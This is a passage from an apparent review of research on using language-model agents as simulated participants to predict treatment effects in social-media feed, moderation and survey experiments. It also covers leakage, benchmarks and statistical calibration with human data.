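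In Sweden, no model trained on the pilot did better than a forecast of zero effect. In Ghana some did, especially those also trained on related trials, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Without the pilot, the models did much worse. Four models trained only on related studies predicted that a Swedish payment of 200 kronor would change the vaccination rate by 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points. The true effect was 4.7. One untrained model came close to the Swedish results, but only because it predicted a vaccination rate of about 2% in every condition. This is an extreme form of compressed variance, in which simulated participants all give the same answer regardless of the treatment.

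The Swedish trial also shows that a model can predict individuals accurately and still miss an effect. After training on the pilot, the models' individual predictions had 15 to 17% less squared error than a forecast that gave everyone their group's average. Yet the models predicted that the payment would have an effect of only 1.6 to 2.8 points. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that an effect of 5 points changes the measure of individual accuracy by only about 0.002, so a model can miss the effect entirely and score almost as well. The models' individual accuracy came from four questions about attitudes to vaccines, and an ordinary regression on those questions did equally well.

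This is a reason for caution about further training in general. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, and the best model's predictions for new studies came 36% closer to the distribution of human answers. This result does not show how much better the model predicts the difference between two conditions.

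Language models can predict treatment effects more accurately than a forecast of zero when researchers ask them for the effects directly instead of having them play participants. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics experiments and asked for each effect. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had a mean squared error of 0.021 squared standard deviations over 862 effects from 21 papers, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. Where Vivalt could subtract the noise in the human results, the model's error was 0.015, compared with 0.038 for predicting zero.

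The direct forecasts were also close to the right scale, unlike those in Manning and colleagues' 2024 study, where GPT-4's direct predictions averaged 13 times the simulated effects. Vivalt simulated no participants, so the result does not validate simulated experiments, but it does give them a harder standard to meet. A company that simulates thousands of customers should also prompt the same model once for a direct forecast, because the simulation is worth running only if it predicts better than that forecast.

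### Prediction or recall

If the paper reporting an experiment was in a language model's training data, a simulator built on that model can look more accurate than it will be on a new treatment. Researchers have seldom checked for this data leakage. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared language models with people. Only one of those studies, by Hewitt and colleagues, tested the models on new material alongside human forecasters.

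In that study, GPT-4 remained accurate on experiments that were unpublished when its training data ended. The *Nature* version confirms this for experiments that had been neither published nor posted online by then. Vivalt used only papers whose results first became public after each model's cutoff date. She also searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports, and asked the models to flag any result they recalled. In case some results had still leaked, she removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to about half of the sample. The models' forecasts were still more accurate than using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast.

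Recall therefore cannot explain all of the models' success. But an unpublished experiment can closely resemble published ones, and predicting its result from theirs is legitimate but easier than predicting the effect of something new. Batistoni and colleagues point out that models trained on large collections of experiments get much of their accuracy from studies that closely resemble those in their training data. An unusual feed design may have no similar studies to predict from, unlike a message about a familiar political issue, which has many.

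For a single published study, it can be hard to tell recall from prediction. In the Swedish trial, GPT-4o estimated the effect of the payment at 4.2 points, the same as in the published paper, but the effect among the participants used for testing was 4.7. The match suggests recall, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the training data. A model may also fail to reproduce a study that is in its training data. The open model OLMo 2 did not reproduce the results of the Swedish trial, although its public training data include the trial.

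*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that models can recognise a study without reproducing its results. It rebuilds 12 classic experiments from 1946 to 2007 on errors of judgement, economic games and social psychology. Ten models took the place of the participants, with the original instructions, sample sizes and statistical tests. The models recognised nearly all the studies but reproduced them poorly, and did worst on the economic games, which are the best known. Rewording and disguising the tasks changed the scores by at most 5.2 percentage points, so memorised wording cannot have mattered much.

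Liu and colleagues score significance and size separately. The first score is the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists:

agreement = πₕπₐ + (1 − πₕ)(1 − πₐ)

πₕ is the probability that the effect is real given the human data, and πₐ is the same probability given the simulated data. If the human data make an effect almost certain and the simulated data put its probability at 0.13, the agreement is also about 0.13. A refined version of the measure gives a score near zero when the simulated effect is in the opposite direction to the human one. The best combination of model and persona scored 0.53, and the average was about 0.40.

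The score for size is the correlation between human and simulated effects, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls when the simulated effects have the wrong average or spread. The best score was 0.265, while a perfect repetition of the experiments on people would score about 0.93 because of sampling noise. For the best score, the factor was 0.90 but the correlation was only 0.29, so the simulated effects were about the right size overall but often weren't largest in the experiments where the human effects were largest.

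Hewitt and colleagues found the reverse, a high correlation but exaggerated effect sizes. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Their surveys mostly measured how people react to a message, while many of the classic experiments depend on people making characteristic mistakes or guessing what another player will do. A change to a news feed is more like the surveys, so the low correlation does not necessarily mean that simulators will do poorly on feeds.

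The scores are also weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because Liu and colleagues mostly used small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. In their tests, larger models did not reliably do better, and the choice of persona often mattered more. Adding basic facts such as age and occupation helped nine of the ten models, but also adding a life story helped some and harmed others.

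The benchmark includes only effects that other researchers had replicated, so a simulator that found an effect in every experiment would score well on significance. This means the benchmark cannot detect false positives like those Cui and colleagues found. A harder test would have current models play the participants in experiments from after the models' training cutoffs, including some experiments whose treatments had no effect. It would then compare the simulated effects with both a forecast of zero and the model's own direct forecast.

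## Do the effects still match when agents interact on a platform?

Users on a simulated platform read one another's posts, so one user's error changes what others see and do, whereas an error in a simulated survey response affects only that one answer. A model that predicts survey effects well could therefore still mispredict the effects of a feed experiment.

In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models handle this by rebuilding 30 classic group experiments as a benchmark called REFLEX. The experiments cover topics such as public goods, gossip, online markets and the spread of behaviour through networks. They used each of eight language models in two ways. First, they described each experiment and asked the model whether the treatment would raise or lower the outcome. Then they had the model play all the participants, between 4 and 16 of them and usually over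 several rounds, while software calculated the outcome from the participants' actions.

### Why matching individuals is not enough

Zheng and colleagues use the term "bias cascade" for a small difference between models and people that grows as simulated participants act and respond to one another. They give two invented examples of simulators that would pass an ordinary check and still get the effect wrong.

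In the first case, a treatment persuades people that cooperating benefits them. The share who believe this rises from 25% to 75% among both real and simulated participants. Real participants cooperate only if they believe it benefits them, so their cooperation rate also rises from 25% to 75%. Simulated participants always cooperate because the model has learned to be agreeable, so their rate is 100% in both conditions and the simulated effect is zero.

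In the second example, two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again, and succeed if their second choices match. The first player always repeats their first choice. In the control condition, the second player cannot see that number and also repeats their own, so the two match half the time. In the treatment condition, the second player sees it. A human second player copies it and the pair always succeeds, while a simulated one picks the opposite and the pair always fails. The treatment therefore raises success by 50 percentage points among people and lowers it by 50 in the simulation, even though every player, human or simulated, chooses 1 exactly half the time in both rounds and both conditions.

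Comparing only how often real and simulated users post, like or reply would not reveal the second error, so the comparison also has to cover how users respond to one another.

### Thirty classic experiments on groups

REFLEX scores a model by the share of its results that go in the same direction as the human finding, minus the share that go in the opposite direction. Random guessing between the two directions would average zero. GLM-5.3, the best of the eight models, scored 0.847 when asked for the direction and 0.453 when it had to produce the effect by simulation. In its simulations, 66% of results matched the human direction, 21% went in the opposite direction and the rest showed no difference. The other seven models scored between 0.140 and 0.307 in simulation. All eight did better when asked for the direction than when they had to simulate the effect.

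The scores for stating effects are less impressive than they look, because the treatment raised the outcome in 27 of the 30 experiments and a forecaster who always predicted an increase would score 0.80. Only GLM-5.3 scored higher. The simulated participants could not use this shortcut because they did not know what the experiment was about, so the low simulation scores are still informative.

Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main cause. When Zheng and colleagues put GLM-5.3's own prediction into its context before the simulation, the score rose only to 0.520, an improvement that chance could explain. Doubling the number of participants also made no clear difference.

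Results varied far more between experiments than between models. Averaged over the eight models, the simulation score was 0.533 for experiments on markets, reputation and labour, but 0.011 for those on networks, communication and collective intelligence. For the second group, which is the closest to a social platform, the models scored 0.596 when simply asked for the direction of the effect.

One of the network experiments shows how such a failure happens. Sixteen people each have four contacts, and two of the sixteen start with a new behaviour. In the original study, the behaviour spread further when contacts formed tight clusters, where people hear about it from several contacts. In one simulated run, four of the fourteen others adopted it in the clustered network and seven in the random one. Half of the participants who heard about it adopted it in both networks. But in the clustered network,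 all the adopters were in one neighbourhood, and the four participants linking it to the rest did not adopt, so only eight people heard about the behaviour. Three of the five runs reversed the human finding in this way.

In other simulations, behavior was at or near its limit in every condition, so the treatment could not show an effect. In an experiment on ratings, all twelve simulated readers upvoted a comment whether its starting score was −1, 0 or +1. In an experiment on a shared resource, participants used up nearly all of it in the first two rounds whether or not they could see what others took. The models did much better when the treatment gave each participant an obvious reason to act differently. In one run of a public goods game, contributions fell from 46% to zero over five rounds when players could not punish each other, and rose from 49% to 56% when they could.

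Zheng and colleagues also sorted the experiments by the number of stages between the treatment and the outcome. The last column shows their published results averaged over the eight models.

| What lies between treatment and outcome | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, a single action decides the outcome | 4 | 0.54 |
| One response from another participant or the environment | 9 | 0.34 |
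| Build-up over several rounds | 9 | 0.29 |
| Strategic expectations, pooled information or transmission between generations | 8 | 0.08 |

A bias cascade would produce this decline, and the decline remains in a regression that adjusts for other features of the runs. But it is weak evidence that errors accumulate. The first row is based on four experiments, two of which scored 1.000 and the other two 0.000 and 0.150, while one experiment in the last row also scored 1.000. Zheng and colleagues assigned the levels by hand, and experiments with more stages also differ from the others in subject. A researcher could look for where the errors enter by replaying what people did in the early rounds and letting the model take over later. This would require complete records of individual behaviour, which Zheng and colleagues did not have for the classic studies.

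Small changes in wording had a large effect on the simulation score. Zheng and colleagues reworded the general instruction that tells GLM-5.3 what role to play, keeping the meaning almost the same. Across five versions, the model's score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593, a wider spread than the gap between the best and worst of the eight models.

The scoring ignores the size of an effect and counts any difference larger than one ten-billionth, so a tiny chance difference in the right direction gets the same score as a large, stable one. The benchmark also treats the direction reported in a single study as the truth for each experiment, so a simulator loses points if it fails to reproduce a fluke. The eight models include none of the most capable ones of late 2026.

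The simulated environments can produce the right answers. Zheng and colleagues tested this by asking GLM-5.3 to write fixed rules for the participants in a single attempt, then running the experiments with those rules in place of the language model. The rules scored 0.853, much better than the language model they replaced. This is a version of the simple-rule test that critics of these simulations recommend. But GLM-5.3 knew exactly how the environment calculates outcomes when it wrote the rules, and could build in the effects it expected. The rules scored almost the same as its direct predictions, so they may be little more than those predictions in another form.

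### Experiments on simulated feeds

Experiments on simulated platforms involve more users than REFLEX and seldom have a human result to compare with. An early example, *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-3.5 to simulate 500 users who shared and discussed the news of 1 July 2020. Their personas came from a national survey of American voters. The researchers chose a date just after the model's training data ended, so that the data would cover the background to the news but not what happened next.

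The study compared three feeds. The first showed the most liked and discussed posts from the 30 people each user followed, who mostly shared the user's politics. The second showed the most liked and discussed posts from everyone. The third, a "bridging" feed, also drew on everyone's posts but ranked each one by how many likes it got from the party opposed to its author's. The outcomes were the amount of interaction between parties and the toxicity of the comments, as scored by Perspective, an automated tool from Google.

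The bridging feed produced more constructive and less toxic conversation across party lines than the other two feeds. The comparison with the second feed is cleaner because the two differ only in how they rank posts, whereas the first feed also limits whose posts a user can see. Törnberg and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They planned to have people judge how realistic the conversations were, but reported the results before doing so. That check would still not have shown whether real users would respond to a bridging feed in the same way.

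Two years later, a larger test gave less hopeful results. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025), who also reviewed the weak validation of such simulations, built a platform where 500 users played by GPT-4o-mini could post, repost and follow each other. Each user's feed had five posts from people they followed and five from others, chosen mainly by how often users had reposted them. The follower network started with no structure and grew over 10,000 steps.

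Without any intervention, the platform developed three familiar problems. About 92% of follows stayed within a party. A tenth of users held at least three quarters of all followers. More partisan users attracted slightly more followers and reposts (both correlations were about 0.1). Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes, running each one five times.

A chronological feed reduced inequality the most. The most popular user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. But it left the parties just as separate and strengthened the link between partisanship and attention. Ranking posts by signs of empathy and reasoning in the text, another kind of bridging, weakened that link and raised the share of follows across party lines from about 8% to 13%. But it also slightly increased inequality. Showing more posts from the other party and hiding users' biographies each changed little. Hiding follower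 and repost counts also left the three problems in place, though users followed and reposted somewhat more.

Even the gain from this bridging feed is uncertain. Larooij and Törnberg measure separation with an index that runs from −1, when all follows stay within a party, to +1, when all cross party lines. Bridging raised the average from −0.84 to −0.74, but one of the five untreated runs also scored −0.74. The difference between the averages is probably larger than chance alone would produce, but the study tested six interventions on several outcomes, so a few such differences would appear even if no intervention worked.

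Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the basic design of social media, since they appeared without a recommendation algorithm. This fits the separation between parties, which persisted under a chronological feed, but it fits the inequality in followers less well, because the original feed favoured widely reposted posts. Removing that feature lowered the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51 (0 is perfect equality and 1 means one user has all the followers).

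They also treat the results as upper bounds on what such changes could do in reality, because they tested extreme versions of each one. That holds only if people respond no more strongly than the simulated users. If GPT-4o-mini plays a "Republican" persona as a more rigid partisan than most Republicans are, a real intervention could achieve more than the simulated one. The simulation might also miss drawbacks. Earlier studies of real platforms suggest that people use a platform less when its feed is chronological, but the simulated users were about as active as before, and the software did not let them lose interest and leave.

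Larooij and Törnberg validated their simulation by reproducing known patterns, which two other language models also produced on the unmodified platform. They acknowledge the limits of this validation and call their findings a starting point.

### Moderation and learned policies

*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* describes COSMOS, which simulates discussions on contentious topics with and without moderation. An open model without the usual safety training plays 30 users, because an ordinary chatbot would rarely insult anyone. When a user posts something toxic in the moderated version, the software bans them or adds a moderator's message to their memory.

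COSMOS matches the two versions unusually closely. The same users write at the same times and reply to the same posts, and the model produces the same text whenever the prompt is the same, so all differences begin with moderation. The drawback is that a warning can make users more polite but can't lead them to write less, join a different thread or leave the platform in annoyance, although a ban can silence them.

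The researchers compared one standard message with personalised messages that a language model wrote for each user. The table gives the change in total toxicity in each of five runs.

| Moderator's message | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | −6% | +4% | −5% | −6% | +5% | −1.6% |
| Personalised, any tone | −9% | 0% | −8% | −11% | −11% | −7.8% |
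| Personalised, empathetic | −10% | +6% | −6% | −2% | −5% | −3.4% |
| Personalised, authoritative | −5% | +6% | −4% | −3% | −2% | −1.6% |

The paper concludes that personalised moderation works better, but its statistical test treats posts, rather than runs, as independent. The first personalised version beat the standard message in all five runs. If the two were equally good, one or the other would win all five runs about 6% of the time. But the authoritative version did worse than the standard message in four of the five runs, so the evidence supports letting the moderator choose a tone more than it supports personalisation in general.

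Bans had much larger effects. Banning users at their second toxic post roughly halved total toxicity but also removed 45% of all content. Deleting 45% of posts at random would have cut toxicity by about 45%, so the bans were hardly better targeted than random deletion.

To check realism, the researchers compared the simulated unmoderated discussions with Reddit comments by people whose personality scores were known. Less agreeable users were more toxic in both, though the correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was stronger in the simulation (−0.32 versus −0.18). The spread of toxicity also matched closely, but the researchers had chosen their prompt from three candidates partly because it produced this match. They did not test whether a moderator's message affects real people as it affects simulated users, and they name this as a next step.

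Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySim*, go further by having software search for the best policy inside the simulator. They simulate users with a small open model that they trained on real Twitter posts. A recommendation program tries different pairings of users and posts and gradually favours those that earn the highest reward, based on how the simulated users react. One reward is high when users with opposing views engage with each other and falls as their replies become toxic.

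In a simulated debate about abortion law, the learned policy raised the share of interactions between opposing sides from 4% to 56%, while average toxicity fell from 0.056 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, which controlled how widely each user's posts spread, the share of misinformation fell from 40% to 24%. Two simpler learning methods lowered it to 26% and 30%. Huang and colleagues do not report how much these figures vary between runs.

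The policy also moved the average opinion of anti-abortion legislation towards support, from 0.01 to 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, a side effect that Huang and colleagues do not discuss. A real platform would face a scandal if a policy meant to get users talking also shifted their views on abortion. The spread of opinions barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.48, but Huang and colleagues say it fell and cite this as evidence of greater diversity. A smaller spread would have meant less diversity.

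Learned policies need more validation than fixed ones because the search for a policy exploits whatever the simulated users respond to, including their quirks. If a quirk makes simulated users reply politely to any opponent who mentions a family member, the program will learn to recommend posts that mention family members. The policy will then score well in the simulator, since the same quirk produces both the reward and the final score. At a minimum, researchers should test a learned policy on simulated users that run on a different model, though only an experiment on people could show that it works for them.

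Huang and colleagues compared their simulated users' behaviour with real data. After training, the model picked the same action, such as posting or reposting, as the real user 66% of the time, compared with 61% before training and 36% for random choice. They also fed in news about the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling and later events, and the group's average opinion fell and then recovered. They say this mirrored the trajectory they expected, but they did not compare it with opinion polls.

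### A feed experiment with a human benchmark

Li and colleagues added news posts to simulated Twitter feeds and, unlike most such studies, compared part of their results with a treatment effect measured on people. They analysed 13,835 simulated users in five conditions. The last column shows the increase in news as a share of users' actions divided by the increase in news as a share of the feed, both in percentage points.

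| Condition | News actions per round | News as a share of actions | Rise in actions per point of added news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.027 | 1.1% | – |
| Two news posts, random places | 0.227 | 7.6% | 1.33 |
| Four news posts, random places | 0.363 | 12.0% | 1.11 |
| Two news posts under celebrities' names | 0.347 | 15.0% | 2.8 |
| Two news posts, first and third place | 1.618 | 40.8% | 8.1 |

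The human benchmark is a 2024 field experiment by Xudong Yu and colleagues, which nudged YouTube's algorithm to recommend more news. The share of news in recommendations rose by 12.0 percentage points, and its share of what people watched rose by 16.3 points, or 1.36 times as much. Li and colleagues consider this ratio close to their own ratios of 1.33 and 1.11.

But a user who picked posts at random would score 1.00, because if news makes up five more points of the feed, it also makes up five more points of random clicks. All three figures are close to this baseline, so the agreement shows mainly that neither people nor simulated users avoid news when they get more of it. The human ratio also depends on a recalculation. Yu and colleagues reported a rise of 8.7 points in recommended news, which would give a ratio of 1.87. Li and colleagues had good reason to recompute the rise for the same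 people and days as the outcome, but the close match exists only with their figure. The outcomes also differ, since one is watching a video and the other is liking or reposting a tweet.

The most striking result, from moving news to the top of the feed, has no human data to compare it with. These simulated users responded strongly to position, acting on 85% of the posts in first place in the control condition and on 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower. An ordinary post in first place drew 0.99 actions on average, and a news post that landed there by chance drew 0.94. Any post in first place would therefore have drawn about three fifths of the 1.618 actions in the last row.

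People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they do so because they scroll down and many stop before the tenth post. The model receives all forty posts in a single prompt, and language models are known to use some parts of a long prompt more than others. The simulated effect may therefore measure a bias towards early text rather than anything like human attention. Li and colleagues recognise this and advise caution about the effect's size. The 85% figure is also a reason for caution, since people scroll past most posts without doing anything, including many at the top.

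Li and colleagues suggest an experiment that could separate the two explanations by labelling each post with its place in the feed and shuffling the posts in the prompt. If users still favoured posts labelled "first", they would be responding to rank, but if they favoured whatever came first in the prompt, the effect would be an artefact. A more realistic design would show a few posts at a time and let the user decide after each batch whether to keep scrolling.

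Li and colleagues removed users that never acted, which left 2,447 in control and over 2,800 in each of the other conditions. This removal matters less, because the users they kept were active in about 99% of rounds. A user that active would almost never do nothing twenty times in a row, so the removed users were probably failed runs rather than unusually quiet users. If the failures were unrelated to the treatment, removing them does no harm, though it remains odd that so many were in control.

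If they instead chose to do nothing, their news engagement was zero, and a researcher can add them back as zeros. If each condition started with 3,000 users, engagement would be about 0.022 in control, 0.216 with two added posts and 1.55 with posts at the top. The effect of two added posts would fall from 0.200 to about 0.194. The ranking of the conditions stays the same either way.

Li and colleagues' simulated users never interact, which is a more important limit for this question. They all read from a fixed collection of real tweets, cannot write their own posts, and do not see one another's comments. The simulation's limited agreement with a human study is therefore not evidence about effects that pass from user to user. Shirani and Bayati's voting simulation can be compared with a human experiment on spillover, and the simulated spillover was much too weak.

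### Does a realistic society give realistic effects?

Because human experiments on whole platforms are rare, researchers often compare an untreated simulated society with a real one instead. Larooij and Törnberg compared the shape of the follower network, the COSMOS researchers compared the distribution of toxic posts, and Huang and colleagues compared the mix of actions. Simon Münker and colleagues, whom Li and colleagues cite, argue that nobody should trust simulated communication on social networks without a test of this kind. A 2026 benchmark by Raad Bin Tareaf, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, separately scores how well agents match the distribution of human behaviour and how well they adapt to context.

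A simulator that fails such tests is a poor basis for conclusions about people, but one that passes may still mispredict the effect of changing the platform. Suppose 10% of replies on a real platform are hostile, and two simulators both reproduce this figure. In the first, users become hostile when they read hostile posts. In the second, one persona in ten is written to be hostile and the rest never are. Moving hostile posts down the feed reduces hostility in the first simulator but not in the second. Before that change, both simulators show the same averages and distributions of hostility, so a company can't use these to decide which simulator to trust.

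As evidence of this problem, Zheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zonghan Li and Feng Ji, which found that choosing models, prompts or target populations for their accuracy on individual responses did not consistently reduce errors in treatment effects. A better test would measure how behaviour changes when conditions change. Real platforms provide some data for this even without an experiment. For example, an outage or a redesign may alter everybody's feed on a known date, although other events on that date can confound the comparison.

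The most convincing test is the one Li and colleagues propose, which is to publish a simulator's forecast and then run the experiment on people. One candidate is their simulation's prediction that news posts get about 50% more engagement under celebrities' names than under the names of news outlets, mostly through reposts and follows. They found no directly comparable human study. For effects that spread between users, the human experiment would have to change the feed for whole communities at once, and the forecast would have to include an estimate of how much of the effect reaches people through others.

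## Can data from people correct a simulated estimate?

Researchers can combine a simulator with data from people in three ways. In the most common, which Hullman and colleagues call validate-then-simulate, a researcher shows that the simulator reproduces some known human results and then relies on it alone for new questions. In simulate-then-validate, the researcher tries many designs in the simulator and tests the promising ones on people. In statistical calibration, the researcher collects human and simulated answers for the same study and uses the human answers to remove the simulator's error from the estimate.

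### Why past success gives no guarantee

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, set out two conditions that must hold before a model's answers can replace human ones. The studies used to check the model must be free of data leakage, and the model's errors must not change the estimate. Keeping the errors small is not enough, because even small errors distort an effect if they differ between treatment and control.

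A simulator's success on earlier studies cannot guarantee that its errors will be harmless in a new study, because the errors depend on the treatment, which differs in the new study. Hullman and colleagues add that a researcher who could be sure the errors were harmless would no longer need the simulator.

They describe one exception, a design by Manning and Horton. In it, researchers list every scenario of interest in advance, for example by varying the number of players and the starting budget in a game, and test a random sample of the list on people. They then use the simulator's error on the sample to estimate its error across the whole list. This estimate is valid even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios. A company could do this for a list of banner texts, but the guarantee would not extend to a redesigned feed.

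A record of past successes can also be weaker than it looks. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, examine a common test of agreement, which a simulation passes if its effect is reliably within a margin δ of the human effect. A forecast of zero passes the same test whenever

|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ

where b is the human effect and SE is its standard error. Researchers can check this before they simulate anything. In Hewitt and colleagues' archive of survey experiments, GPT-4's predictions passed for 58 of 156 effects, with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. A forecast of zero would have passed for 42 of those 58. The other 16 are real evidence that GPT-4 responds to treatments, since random noise around zero would have produced fewer than two such cases.

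The same archive also gives a good reason to trust a simulator on new studies. GPT-4 predicted effects that were too large, so Shao and colleagues rescaled its predictions for each experiment by a factor estimated from the others. The squared error was 10% lower than that of a forecast of zero before rescaling, and 66% lower afterwards. Human data from old experiments can therefore improve a prediction about a new one that resembles them. But these were all survey experiments on Americans, and a factor learned from them could be badly wrong for an experiment on a social media feed.

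### Simulating first and testing afterwards

Exploratory work does not need a guarantee, because the researcher draws the conclusion from the later test on people. An error in the simulator can lead the researcher to waste an experiment or miss a good design, but it cannot produce a false finding by itself.

Suppose a company has 20 feed designs, of which 4 would reduce hostility, and can test only 5 on people. If it picks 5 at random, it will test one good design on average. If it first screens the designs with a simulator, and 70% of the good designs and 40% of the others pass, about 9 designs remain, of which about 30% are good. Testing 5 of those would include 1.5 good designs on average. The benefit comes entirely from the difference between the two pass rates. If 80% of both kinds pass, much as in the worst case from Cui and colleagues' simulations, screening is no better than picking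 at random.

The usual alternative is a small pilot on people. Hullman and colleagues point out that such pilots are noisy, so many of their apparent successes are flukes. A large simulation has little noise but an unknown bias, and since most real effects are small, even a slight bias can fill the shortlist with designs that have no effect. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish their simulated rankings alongside the later human results, which would show how far such rankings can be trusted. They also suggest simulating published experiments to decide which most need repeating on people.

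### The calibrated estimator

Calibration combines a large simulated sample with a small human one. Suppose a company wants to know the average rating, from 0 to 10, that its users would give a new feed. It has a model predict the ratings of 100,000 users. It also surveys 500 other users and has the model predict their ratings.

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Predictions for the 100,000 users | 7.0 |
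| Predictions for the 500 surveyed users | 7.2 |
| Actual ratings from the 500 surveyed users | 5.1 |

The predictions for the surveyed users are 2.1 points too high, so the company subtracts 2.1 from 7.0 and gets 4.9. In general,

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)]

N is the number of simulated users and n is the number of people. X̃ⱼ is the characteristics of simulated user j, Xᵢ is the characteristics of person i, f is the model's prediction and Y is a person's actual answer. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

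The model's bias cancels, however large it is. If the true mean is μ and the bias is b, the predictions average μ + b. The first term then averages μ + b, and the second averages μ − (μ + b) = −b, so their sum averages μ.

In this example, the survey alone gives an estimate of 5.1. The model rates the surveyed users 0.2 points higher than users in general, which suggests that the survey happened to reach slightly keener people, so the calibrated estimate is 0.2 lower. The model's ratings are far too high, but that makes no difference as long as they are higher for keener users than for less keen ones.

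The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

Adding simulated users shrinks the first term but not the second. If predictions and answers have equal variance and a correlation of r, the second term is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the estimate from the survey alone. If r is below 0.5, the company would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model.

Giving the predictions a weight, λ, solves this problem:

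estimate = mean of Y − λ × (mean prediction for people surveyed − mean prediction for simulated users)

The two means in brackets have the same expected value, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. A λ of 1 gives the original formula, and a λ of 0 gives the survey alone. As Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, explain, the best weight is Cov(Y, f)/[(1 + n/N)Var(f)]. The variance is then

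(Var(Y)/n) × [1 − r²/(1 + n/N)]

which is never larger than that of the survey alone. In practice the researcher has to estimate the weight, which adds a small error in large samples.

All this depends on how the company collects its data. The people surveyed must be a random sample of the population of interest, or the researcher must be able to reweight them to match it. If the survey reaches mostly enthusiasts and the model's predictions don't reflect their enthusiasm, the estimate will be too high. The simulated users' descriptions must also come from the population of interest. The model and prompt must be the same for both samples, because otherwise the two biases differ and do not cancel. The company must not train the model on the 500 answers, because the model's errors would then be smaller for those people than for everyone else.

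### How much precision it adds

With a very large simulated sample, n people provide as much information as n/(1 − r²) people would without the simulator, where r is the correlation between its predictions and people's answers. For a treatment effect, the researcher calibrates each condition separately, so r is the correlation within a condition. A simulator can therefore predict the effect exactly but add no information. For example, if it predicts a rating of 5 for everyone in control and 6 for everyone in treatment, its predictions don't vary within either condition, and r is zero.

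*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation in several real experiments. In two, on organ donation and green energy, GPT-5.4 received a long profile of each participant based on about 500 earlier survey answers. In a third, on marketing emails, it received eight facts about each customer. The table applies the formula to the measured correlations and to some round figures.

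| Correlation | 1,000 people count as | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 1,011 | Visits after a marketing email |
| 0.13 | 1,017 | Organ donation |
| 0.20 | 1,042 | – |
| 0.37 | 1,159 | Green energy |
| 0.50 | 1,333 | – |
| 0.70 | 1,961 | – |
| 0.90 | 5,263 | – |

Other results are in the same range. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, proposed treating model predictions as extra, less reliable observations in a study of people. They added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the combination was worth at most 11,275 human decisions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions. Hullman and colleagues cite another project that calibrated two large surveys with 100 human answers and gained up to 14%.

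Whether such gains are worthwhile depends on the study's size. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) uses prices of five dollars per human answer and one cent per prediction. At those prices, 1,275 more human decisions would cost 6,375 dollars, while predictions for all 110,000 cases would cost 1,100 dollars. In a survey of 100 people, a gain of 14% would save only 70 dollars.

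Their software for planning such studies gives a more optimistic example, based on invented data. With a budget of 5,000 dollars, it recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants instead of 1,000 people, and the expected precision is that of a study with about 1,900 people. In the invented data, the predictions have correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77 with the outcomes. With the correlation of 0.37 from the green energy experiment, the same plan would have the precision of a study with roughly 1,100 people.

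Better models should raise these correlations, but only up to a limit, because people do not always give the same answer twice. If two answers from the same person correlate at 0.6, a perfect prediction of that person's usual answer would correlate at √0.6, or 0.77, with any single answer. The human sample could then give at most the precision of a sample 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times its size.

Without a human sample, the choice of model and prompt becomes a serious problem. When Ludwig and colleagues used language models to label texts in finance and politics, their estimates varied in size, sign and statistical significance depending on the model and prompt. They conclude that simulated participants can supplement a small human sample but not fully replace it.

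### Predictions in an ordinary experiment

In an experiment on real users, the company measures everyone's outcome, so it does not need a separate simulated sample. Arbour and colleagues argue that it does not need a new statistical method either. The model predicts each participant's outcome from information collected before the treatment, and the researcher includes the prediction in the regression that estimates the effect, as one would include age. This multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. The regression also estimates the prediction's weight, so if the predictions are useless, the weight is close to zero and the result is close to the ordinary comparison.

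Methods that rely more on the predictions did worse on the same data. In the organ donation experiment, giving the predictions full weight raised the variance by 36%, while regression lowered it by 2%. A method that fills in each person's missing potential outcome with the model's prediction estimated effects with the wrong sign in both experiments. For green energy, it estimated an effect of −0.20, compared with 0.25 in the actual data.

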